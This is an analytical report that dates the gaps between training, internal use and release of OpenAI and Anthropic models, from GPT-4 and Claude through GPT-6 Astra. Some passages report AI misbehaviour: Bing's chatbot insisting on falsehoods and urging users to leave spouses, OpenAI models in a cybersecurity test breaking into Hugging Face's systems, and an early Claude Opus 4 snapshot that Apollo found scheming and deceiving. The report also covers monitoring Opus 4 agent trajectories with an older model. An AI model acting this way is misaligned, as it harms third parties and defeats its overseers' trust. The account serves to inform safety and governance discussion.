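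The chatbot quickly became famous for behaving badly. Fortune (2023) describes it insisting that false information was correct and trying to persuade users to leave their spouses. In a conversation that circulated on Reddit, it told someone, "You have not been a good user." Microsoft tried various ways to limit its arguments with users.

This closely fits Schulman's description of the early fine-tuned models. If OpenAI had had a polished GPT-4 since August, Microsoft would hardly have launched its most important new product in years with a version that argued with users about facts. The evidence is limited because Microsoft customised the model and controlled how Bing used it. "Early version" might also mean a snapshot that was already months old, in which case OpenAI could have had a much better one by February.

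Microsoft offered an early version of GPT-4 to the public through Bing on 7 February, even though it was not well behaved. By Microsoft's standards, then, the model was ready for release by that date at the latest. OpenAI began selling it under its own name five weeks later.

The evidence favours the second reading, that pretraining ended in August and most of the next seven months went into making the model usable, with safety a large part of that work. Caution probably lengthened the delay, perhaps by a few weeks, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure it. Because the seven months include post-training, they aren't comparable to intervals that start when post-training ends, such as the three weeks for Llama 2.

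### Who had GPT-4 before the public

The outside experts were probably among the first people outside OpenAI to use the model, because OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022. OpenAI did not publish when any of them got access. The system card also omits ARC's dates.

Bill Gates has said that he challenged OpenAI in mid-2022 to build a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, and that in September the company showed him GPT-4 answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. The demonstration shows that a working version existed within weeks of the end of pretraining, though seeing a demonstration is less than being able to use the model freely.

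Researchers at Microsoft reportedly began testing an early version that autumn. In a paper published in March 2023, they claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in it and said that OpenAI had still been actively developing it when they tested it. The paper is further evidence that GPT-4 was already very capable in 2022 but unfinished.

Some companies needed early access to have products ready for launch day. OpenAI mentions Khan Academy, an education nonprofit that built a tutor on OpenAI's technology, and the payments company Stripe had used OpenAI's testing software to check a documentation tool. OpenAI's launch post also cites an analysis of the bar exam co-written by staff at Casetext, a legal-software company, so Casetext had presumably used the model by then. None of these sources gives the date when access began.

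Bing's users were by far the largest group, and Microsoft hadn't told them which model they were using. Their access doesn't count as general availability under the rule used for Gemini, because people had to join a waitlist for the preview. Fortune reported on 16 March that Microsoft was opening the chatbot to everyone, but by then anyone willing to pay could already use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

Kahn recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an event in January 2023 that "the GPT-4 rumor mill is a ridiculous thing". Altman was trying to lower expectations of what the model could do. By then, pretraining had been finished for about five months, and outside experts had been testing versions of the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, much sooner than his remark might have led listeners to expect.

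The start of OpenAI's own internal use is harder to date. OpenAI's launch post says that staff had been using GPT-4 "with great impact" in support, sales, content moderation and programming. Use in four such different kinds of work is good evidence that it was widespread, but the post doesn't give a start date. Pistillo's figure of six months of internal availability doesn't establish one either, because the system card describes only safety work during that time. Staff could have been using GPT-4 for anywhere from a few weeks, about the least time needed to notice a great impact, to seven months before release (speculative).

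### Developers and images

GPT-4 became generally available on 14 March 2023, when any adult in a supported country could use it by paying for ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI capped the number of messages subscribers could send. Developers had to join a waitlist for the API, and OpenAI invited them gradually to "balance capacity with demand". OpenAI was short of computing power, so this part of the delay is not evidence of how safe it considered the model.

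General API access is commonly dated to 6 July 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-4 to existing developers with a record of paying their bills. New developers got access later that month. Existing developers who hadn't come off the waitlist waited 114 days longer than ChatGPT subscribers and got access 10 to 11 months after pretraining ended.

Image input reached the public later than text. In March, OpenAI presented GPT-4 as able to read both pictures and text, and published test results for both. But at first it gave image input to only one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind and partially sighted people. The system card explicitly excluded images, so the safety results OpenAI published in March did not cover them.

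OpenAI announced on 25 September 2023 that ChatGPT's paying users would get image input over the following two weeks. It wrote in its documentation for the release that it had finished training the image version in 2022, without naming the month. Even if training ended on the last day of 2022, the public waited almost nine months. If it ended in August along with the rest of GPT-4's pretraining, the wait was 13 to 14 months, about twice as long as for text.

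## OpenAI after GPT-4: o1, o3, GPT-5 and Astra

OpenAI has not said what month training ended for most of its models after GPT-4. Outsiders have to measure the wait for public release from the first day someone outside the company used the model, saw a demonstration or read its test results, which gives only a minimum. The dates below up to March 2026 are mostly the commonly given ones and are likely correct.

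### Whether OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months

o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to write out a long chain of thought before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. A footnote gives their evidence: a project called Q* existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

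Reuters reported on Q* on 22 November 2023, and OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, 295 days later, on 12 September 2024. Treating that interval as the delay before o1's release assumes that Q* and o1 are the same thing, which is doubtful.

Reuters published its story days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Its sources said some researchers thought Q* might be a breakthrough because, with a lot of computing power, it could solve certain maths problems at a grade-school level. Altman soon called the story an "unfortunate leak" but did not explain what had leaked. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI now called the project Strawberry. Two people told Reuters that earlier that year they had seen demonstrations of Q* answering science and maths questions too hard for any model on the market.

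These reports support different dates for the method, the prototype and the finished model:

| What OpenAI had | Evidence | When | Wait until 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promising research method | Reuters on Q* | By 22 November 2023 | Almost 10 months |
| A prototype better than public models | Reuters on the demonstrations | Some time from January to 12 July 2024 | 2 to 8 months |
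| The finished o1-preview | Its release | By 12 September 2024 | Unknown |

The Q* prototype that Reuters described in November 2023 solved grade-school maths problems and was far weaker than o1. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview solved about 45% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students. OpenAI also gave o1-preview's knowledge cutoff as October 2023. The company could hardly have pretrained a network on data up to October, taught it to reason and tested it by the third week of November, so the prototype almost certainly ran on an older model.

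Ten months is therefore a fair estimate of how long OpenAI had a method that outsiders couldn't study, but it is too long for o1 itself. Like measuring LaMDA from its first demonstration, it times a project rather than a model. Buck and Anders want to estimate how much company insiders know that others don't, and the method may well have been the more valuable secret for that purpose. But they list reinforcement learning on chains of thought separately, as a secret about algorithms, so their claim that the *model* was secret for ten months counts the same secret twice.

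There is some evidence that OpenAI used a relative of o1 internally before the release. The Information reported in late August 2024 that OpenAI was using a larger version of Strawberry to generate training data for its next big model, code-named Orion. If the report is right, internal use began at least two weeks before the public got o1-preview. A few engineers can run data generation, so the report doesn't show that staff used the model widely.

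The wait for the full o1 is easier to document. When OpenAI released o1-preview to paying ChatGPT subscribers, it also published results for a stronger model, called o1, which solved about 74% of the AIME problems. OpenAI said it was still working to make o1 as easy to use as its existing models. Subscribers got o1 on 5 December 2024, exactly 12 weeks later. OpenAI kept training the model during that time, so subscribers received a later snapshot than the one with the published scores. Even so, OpenAI's researchers could use a model with the published abilities at least 12 weeks before the public could.

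### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after releasing o1. It published test results and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, then released the model on 16 April 2025, 117 days after the announcement.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April was different from the one that had produced the December results. The clearest evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. The version it tested in December scored 76% within the foundation's cost limit, and 88% with roughly 172 times as much computing power. The released version, tested in April, scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one. The foundation wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the two models were different. The released one used less computing power at every setting, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other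 products.

Part of the drop came from a difference in training data. OpenAI had trained the December version on many of the test's public practice puzzles but had not trained the April version on them. Such practice usually raises scores even when ability is equal. The scores therefore prove that the models differed, but they exaggerate how much ability OpenAI had removed or held back.

Epoch AI's results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 in December, while Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. Any of these could produce a gap even if the model had not changed.

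"o3" has two intervals, one for each version. The December version was never released to the public in that form, so its interval is censored. The April version became generally available on 16 April, but nobody outside OpenAI knows when its post-training ended, so the public's wait may have been anywhere from a few days to most of the 117 days since the December announcement.

On 12 February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would not release o3 as a separate model and would build its technology into GPT-5. He reversed this on 4 April, so for seven of the 17 weeks OpenAI did not officially plan to release o3 separately.

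During those weeks, some people were already using a version of o3 through deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI had adapted this version for browsing, and users could not choose o3 itself. Subscribers to the $200 plan got deep research on 2 February, six weeks after the announcement. Like the early apps built on GPT-3, this did not make the model generally available, so 16 April is still the right release date.

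### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.6

GPT-4.5 is the only model in this group with a reported date for the end of its training. In October 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI's researchers had held a happy hour in September to celebrate finishing the training of Orion. Altman confirmed in February 2025 that Orion was GPT-4.5. He had earlier dismissed the story as fake news, though he may have been objecting to its forecast of a launch by December, which was wrong.

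OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to developers and subscribers to the $200 plan. If The Verge was right, the public waited 150 to 179 days (five to six months) after a stage that was probably pretraining. This range is likely at best, because it depends on one anonymous source. Counting from the declared knowledge cutoff, October 2023, would give a wait of 16 months.

OpenAI released GPT-5 to free and paying users on 7 August 2025. METR had a working version four weeks earlier, so the model existed for at least four weeks before release. OpenAI gave its knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, and training could have ended at any point in the more than nine months between that date and METR's access. OpenAI did not say when internal use began.

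GPT-5 was also not the best model OpenAI had when it launched. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reported that on 19 July 2025, 19 days before the launch, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model worked under the same time limits as the human contestants, without internet access or a calculator. It solved five of the six problems, and OpenAI expected public access to take months, according to the newsletter GenAI Works. No later release can be confidently matched to that model, because OpenAI could have used the same technique in several products. The announcement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones in mathematics, but it doesn't provide a reliable interval between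 training and release.

OpenAI then released new versions of GPT-5 every few weeks or months. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from AI News Today's list of releases, and the date for GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's developer *Changelog*.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence of a working version | Open to any customer | Shortest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | September 2024 (press report) | 27 February 2025 | 5 months |
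| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 (METR's access) | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 12 November 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 11 December 2025 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None | 5 February 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.4 | None | March 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | Internal use of a pre-final version, undated | 23 April 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | None | 9 July 2026 | Unknown |

The release dates of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 are well documented, but the dates of their training and internal use are missing. Knowledge cutoffs give a rough indication of when some of the models were trained. OpenAI declared the same cutoff for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-5, which suggests that they share a base model. GPT-5.2 has a later cutoff of 31 August 2025. The last stage of its training must have ended after that day, so the finished model existed for at most 102 days before release. Pretraining could have ended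 much earlier if OpenAI updated an older base model.

### Astra's training and the July shutdown

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented OpenAI release since GPT-4 because OpenAI published several accounts of why it was slowing down. OpenAI trained the model in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

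| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Declared knowledge cutoff |
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down part of its training system after a security incident |
| 1 August | Mathematical results from an internal version are public |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out critical cyberattack capability |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for later versions of Astra |
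| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the critical threshold |
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations gets access |
| 4 September | The rollout reaches ordinary paying subscribers |
| 8 September | Amazon's cloud customers get access |

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of this only a week later. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, and an unreleased model that OpenAI did not name and has since deactivated. The public will presumably never get that second model, so its interval is censored too. The response to the incident delayed Astra, although Astra played no part in it.

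OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that this included some of Astra's training. Fortune called it a pause in "new model training", which is too broad. Some research resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls, and most of the computing power allocated to Astra between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new security measures.

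Since Astra was already at the reinforcement-learning stage, its pretraining had likely ended by 20 July, at least six and a half weeks before general availability. APIYI's *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026), a notice from a company that resells access to AI models, gives the cutoff as 30 April. If that cutoff refers to the pretraining data, pretraining ended at most 18 weeks before general availability.

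### How much the August decision delayed Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, a model has "critical" cyberattack capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests over the previous few days that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had previously classed its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

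The company paused all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all uses in which Astra could act through tools, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

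In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of that fall. These figures imply how large Astra's share had been. If Astra had A chips and the other models had B:

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models' share of the chips therefore fell from about a quarter before the restrictions to about a tenth a week later, while the total number in use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI slowed Astra considerably, but on this evidence the August restrictions mainly moved work to the company's other models.

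OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, eleven days after the announcement, it had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August, but that run was for later versions of Astra, so the September release did not depend on it.

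OpenAI has not disclosed how long it delayed the release. Fortune (2026) described the delay as "an unspecified amount of time", and nobody outside the company knows the original planned date. The launch came 27 days after the August announcement and 45 days after the July shutdown, but OpenAI would have spent some of that time testing and polishing the model anyway, so neither figure measures the delay. A delay of two to six weeks seems plausible, given the two-week pause and OpenAI's own reference to "several weeks", but this is speculative.

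A spokesperson said the rollout was also gradual because Astra is very large and OpenAI had limited computing capacity to run it. The capacity limit affected the days after 3 September more than the weeks before.

### When staff started using Astra

OpenAI's most direct statement about internal use is in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a post for business customers from the week after the launch, which says the company rolled Astra out internally "weeks before launch". Staff had used the model to edit three hours of video from several cameras and to find the cause of slow sessions in Codex. These examples come from marketing as well as engineering, so use had spread beyond the people who trained the model. "Weeks" must mean at least two, so wide internal use began no later than 20 August.

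Some use of Astra began earlier. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that OpenAI had set "an internal version of Astra" to work on ten mathematical problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Solving such problems is real research, though it may have involved only a small team. The date also shows that OpenAI published mathematics done with Astra before it concluded that the model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. It may have run weaker security tests before then, but the tests that changed its policy came after it had started using Astra.

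The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two steps that OpenAI added before broader internal use of Astra models as coding agents. A model had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, then go through a period of restricted deployment. These steps were part of OpenAI's response to the events of July and August. If they applied to Astra's first wide rollout, that rollout happened between 20 July and 20 August, and the internal-use interval was about two to six and a half weeks.

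This range is speculative. Staff may have used an earlier snapshot widely before the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI may have applied the new steps only to the snapshots that replaced it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts that the head of Codex later called Astra probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it was unreleased. That is consistent with heavy use but doesn't show when it happened.

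OpenAI's staff were therefore using Astra during August while the company held back its release, but under restrictions that had also interrupted much of the company's own work with the model.

### Who had Astra before ordinary customers

A few outsiders may have had Astra as early as many of OpenAI's employees did. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, published a review on launch day after using more than 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The review describes a month of building software, including a partial replacement for the code-hosting site GitHub. If the reviewers used Astra for the whole month, their access began in early August, around the time OpenAI was pausing its own non-compliant work. They were also testing other companies' models, so they may have done some of that month's work without Astra.

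Several companies and the ARC Prize Foundation also tested the model before the launch. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes customers comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and the trading firm Jane Street. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review before the release, but its president, Greg Brockman, declined to give Fortune details of the process. None of these testers has a published start date, so the restricted release began an unknown length of time before 3 September.

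On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to what it called "a limited set of organizations". Axios identified them as members of Daybreak Access, part of OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders. Headlines announced the release that day, but the public could not yet use the model.

### Choosing Astra's release date

OpenAI's developer changelog lists Astra as released on 3 September, but that date evidently marks the launch, not the day any developer could use the model. On the same day, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the model was "not yet generally available", and in its launch post it promised subscribers and developers access "over the coming days".

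By the rule used for Gemini, Astra became generally available on 4 September 2026. That day, the head of Codex wrote that the rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's cheaper subscription for individuals, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. The reseller APIYI provided further evidence of wider access when it announced that Astra was live on the morning of 5 September in China, when it was still the evening of 4 September in the United States.

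The date slightly understates how long some subscribers waited, because the rollout was gradual. Altman called the rollout "messy". OpenAI gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model, counting from 3 September.

Even then, Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks. Using it in the ordinary chat window required a more expensive plan, starting at $100 a month. Under the rule, Astra still counts as generally available on 4 September because Plus subscribers could give it any task through Work for a published price. A reader who thinks of ChatGPT as a chat window could reasonably say that they didn't get Astra that day.

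Other definitions give later dates. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced access for Amazon's cloud customers on 8 September. Free users first got a GPT-6 model in chat on 8 October, and it was the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

The public version of Astra could review code and fix security flaws but refused more advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as demonstrating how an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI first let a small group of testers use the model for those tasks and planned to extend access to approved defenders. As with Claude Fable 5, the general availability date applies to most uses of the model but not all.

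### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The release likely came after 5 November, because OpenAI's developer changelog listed a cybersecurity model that day but not yet GPT-6.2. There is much less evidence about the model's internal use and restricted release than there is for the first Astra, and not enough to establish when either stage began.

GPT-6.2 Astra's training can be dated only by assuming which run produced it. OpenAI had described the large run that it restarted on 28 August as work on "future versions of Astra". If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that run, its post-training ended after 28 August, and at most 13 weeks passed between then and its release. This limit is speculative because the model could equally have come from a smaller or later run, and the true interval might be only a few days.

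Another pause in training and evaluation ended on 1 October. If GPT-6.2 Astra was still in training then, the pause delayed its completion, and OpenAI had at least five weeks afterwards to finish and test it. In that case, any interval that started before the pause includes idle days when no finished model was waiting for release. OpenAI could still release models it had already trained, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, came out during the pause, on 29 September.

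On 8 September, four days after Astra became generally available, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In a post that Liberty reproduces, it credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". If that model was an early GPT-6.2 Astra, the public waited at least eight weeks for it. But "next-generation" is an odd description of a version numbered 6.2, and OpenAI may have meant a different model that was further from release.

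## Claude from 2022 to early 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, a few months before OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, and did not release it that year. *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's strategy statement of 8 March 2023, explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research first. Anthropic worried that showing others what Claude could do would speed up the development of more capable AI, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it.

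### The first Claude

Claude's release is usually dated to 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4's. If "spring" 2022 means March to May, the public waited between nine and a half and twelve and a half months. Anthropic wrote only that it had "trained" the model by then, so it is unclear which stage of training had ended. It also called the 2022 model the "first version" of Claude, and customers probably got a later version. Like the figure for LaMDA, the interval may be a better measure of how long the project took to reach the public than of how long any single model did.

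14 March 2023 is a reasonable date for Claude's general availability. Businesses still had to apply to Anthropic for access, but the public could already ask Claude anything through Poe, a chat app that offers several companies' models. If general availability requires access through Anthropic's own website, the date is 11 July 2023, when the company opened it to people in the United States and the United Kingdom with Claude 2.

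Anthropic said it ended the wait because public models had come closer to Claude's level. If so, competitors' progress determined the release date, and Claude could have been ready much earlier.

Some readers suspected a financial motive for releasing Claude. In the comments on a copy of the statement *Anthropic core views on AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one asked what the release would achieve apart from intensifying the race. Another recalled that limited public access had begun about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested in Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, so the first outside access would have begun around January 2023. That timing fits both a need for money and competition with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022.

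### Near the front, but not at it

Anthropic wanted frontier models because it thought safety research on small ones would miss too much. Some dangers might appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers using a written list of principles. But the company wrote that it must make every effort to keep such research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology.

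In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it rarely published its research on making models more capable because it did not wish to advance the rate of progress. On demonstrating frontier capabilities, it said only that it aimed "to be thoughtful", and it did not promise to stay behind competitors. It also planned to commit not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards, so it evidently expected to build such models.

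Employees seem to have gone further in conversation than the statement did. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement, reported an employee recently saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack, to keep its research relevant, but not at the front, to avoid accelerating the race. The commenter also said that a "smaller" gap still sounded like a lead for Claude. Any such lead ended six days after the statement, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

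### The dispute over Claude 3

On 4 March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 in two sizes, Opus and Sonnet. It reported that Opus, the larger, beat GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on most common benchmarks. Several people who had long followed the company accused it of abandoning a promise.

The critics relied mainly on what they remembered hearing. One writer had discussed the company's plans with Dario Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. Other critics said Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the same impression. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit such a policy, because GPT-4 was stronger than both.

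Critics also cited Anthropic's 2023 statement, which included a pessimistic scenario where AI safety is unsolvable and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced systems. Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though this scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

An employee who had joined in 2023, and had known the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed, replied that they had basically never heard of the supposed promise before Claude 3. A critic answered that another employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022. The first employee disputed the critic's account of the colleague's remark.

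Opus's lead was also small. Anthropic compared it with the original GPT-4 and acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had finished pretraining the original 18 months earlier and presumably had better models in development. This is good evidence that Claude 3 didn't move the frontier far, but it doesn't address the charge that Anthropic had said it would let others go first.

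The critics are probably right that senior people at Anthropic described such a policy in 2022. Several people remember it, and the LessWrong comment appears to predate the dispute by a year, so hindsight can't explain it. But none of this evidence is a written promise, and people can easily mistake a statement of current intentions for a firm commitment.

The company's position has changed since then. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies in democracies must have better models than China's, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still "notably ahead" of a new Chinese model on many tests. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described many of the model's capabilities as state of the art in the industry. Anthropic's risk report from the same month has a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company, such as showing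 that safety practices are practical.

Under the policy the critics describe, Anthropic could hold back a finished model until a competitor caught up. Once it was willing to release ahead of its competitors, it no longer had that reason to wait.

### Release dates from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6

Anthropic gives the month of each release in its Transparency Hub, a website with summaries of its models. The exact days in the table are the commonly reported ones and are likely correct.

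| Model | Released | Best evidence of an earlier working version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | None with a date |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 20 June 2024 | Amodei's remark about its training |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 22 October 2024 | Possibly the same remark |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Never | Rumours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | None with a date |
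| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | A week of monitored internal use of Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | An undated test by the UK government |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Outside testers' access on 24 January |

Anthropic sold both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. People often call the second one "new" Sonnet or, unofficially, Sonnet 3.6.

### How long Claude 3.5 Sonnet waited

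Amodei wrote in his essay that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". Willison dates the essay to 29 January 2025, which puts the training between about 29 January and 29 April 2024. No other public remark by an Anthropic executive dates the training of a Claude model from this period to within a few months.

Amodei did not specify which version of Sonnet he meant. The first came out about seven months before the essay and the second about three months before it. Subtracting the time since release from the time since training gives the wait:

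| Version | Time from release to essay | Wait if trained 9 months before the essay | Wait if trained 12 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (June 2024) | 7 months | 9 − 7 = 2 months | 12 − 7 = 5 months |
| Second (October 2024) | 3 months | 9 − 3 = 6 months | 12 − 3 = 9 months |

The public waited two to five months (52 to 143 days) if Amodei meant the first version, or six to nine months (176 to 267 days) if he meant the second.

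An earlier passage in the essay suggests that Amodei meant the first version. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. That matches the first version's release in June 2024, whereas the second version came out 19 months after GPT-4.

However, the remark about training comes in a comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which was released at the end of December 2024. Anyone comparing it with Sonnet in January 2025 would normally have used the October version, which was then current. Amodei may have been thinking of the October version when he wrote about Sonnet's performance and the older version when he wrote about its release.

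Both waits could also be correct. Both versions have a declared knowledge cutoff of April 2024, which suggests that Anthropic built them on the same pretrained base. If "Sonnet's training" meant the pretraining of that base, the public got its first product after two to five months and its second after six to nine. The longer figure would then include four months in which Anthropic was improving a model that people could already use.

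The phrase "9-12 months ago" is also ambiguous. It may be a rough date, or it may mean that training began twelve months earlier and ended nine months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive presumably knew when his company had trained its best-selling model, which favors the second reading. The April cutoff also supports it, because training that used data from April can't have ended in January. On that reading, only the shorter figure in each row measures the wait from the end of training, which is two months for the first version or six for the second.

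The best estimate for the first version is therefore about two months, though the interval was likely somewhere between two and five months. It is still unclear which stage of training Amodei meant. If he meant pretraining, Anthropic did its post-training and safety tests within those two months and released the finished model almost immediately. If he meant all training, the company had a finished model for about two months before customers did.

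GPT-4 took six to seven and a half months from the end of pretraining to release. The first version of Sonnet had a shorter wait, whichever date in Amodei's range is correct. The second version's wait could be slightly shorter or longer than GPT-4's, so whether Sonnet was released faster than GPT-4 may depend on which version is counted.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it announced that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, would follow later in 2024, but it never released that model. The list of all Claude models in the February 2026 risk report goes from the 3.5 versions of Sonnet and Haiku straight to Sonnet 3.7.

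A rumour spread that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus, kept it internal and used it to improve Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes speculation that the larger model had produced synthetic training data for the smaller one. If true, this would have been an early case of a company holding back a large model and selling a cheaper one trained on its outputs.

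Amodei denied it, writing that Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". His denial is specific and leaves little room for a technical exception, so it is good evidence about how Anthropic made Sonnet, but it doesn't settle whether 3.5 Opus existed. Elsewhere in the essay, he noted that AI companies use some of their chips to train larger models that aren't ready yet or need more than one attempt. Claude 3.5 Opus could have been such a model, or Anthropic could have cancelled it before training.

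Claude 3.5 Opus may have the longest interval of any Claude model, but only if Anthropic finished it. The full length of that interval is unknown because the model has not been released.

### Claude 4: a bad early test and a week of monitoring

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Their system card describes the training data as including public web pages "as of March 2025", and Anthropic's Transparency Hub also lists March as their knowledge cutoff. Their training therefore ended no earlier than March, two months later than the January cutoff suggests, and at most 12 weeks before the release.

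Anthropic used part of the time before release to fix problems in unfinished versions. It hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying it did this to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot because it schemed and deceived so often.

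Anthropic trained the model further and released a later snapshot. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again to test the final model. The criticism is fair because the final model had no comparable outside test to show whether the fix had worked. Anthropic did run its own tests, and later reported that the finished Opus 4 was much more stable than the earliest snapshots, which had often been incoherent and played characters with undesirable goals.

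In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that Opus 4's alignment was still improving rapidly when training ended, and that more of the same training would probably have improved the model further, as it had with Sonnet 4. Anthropic could therefore have delayed Opus 4 to make it better behaved, but judged the existing version good enough.

According to the same report, staff generated about 15,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) with Opus 4 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the first week after the company deployed the model internally. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reviewed more than 95% of them, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. Anthropic did this as part of its evaluation before release, so internal use began at least a week before 22 May.

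More than 2,000 trajectories a day suggests that use went well beyond a small pilot, though a few engineers running many agents could also produce that number. Anthropic said a new model usually takes several days or weeks to become its staff's default, so wide use may have begun some time after first access.

### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

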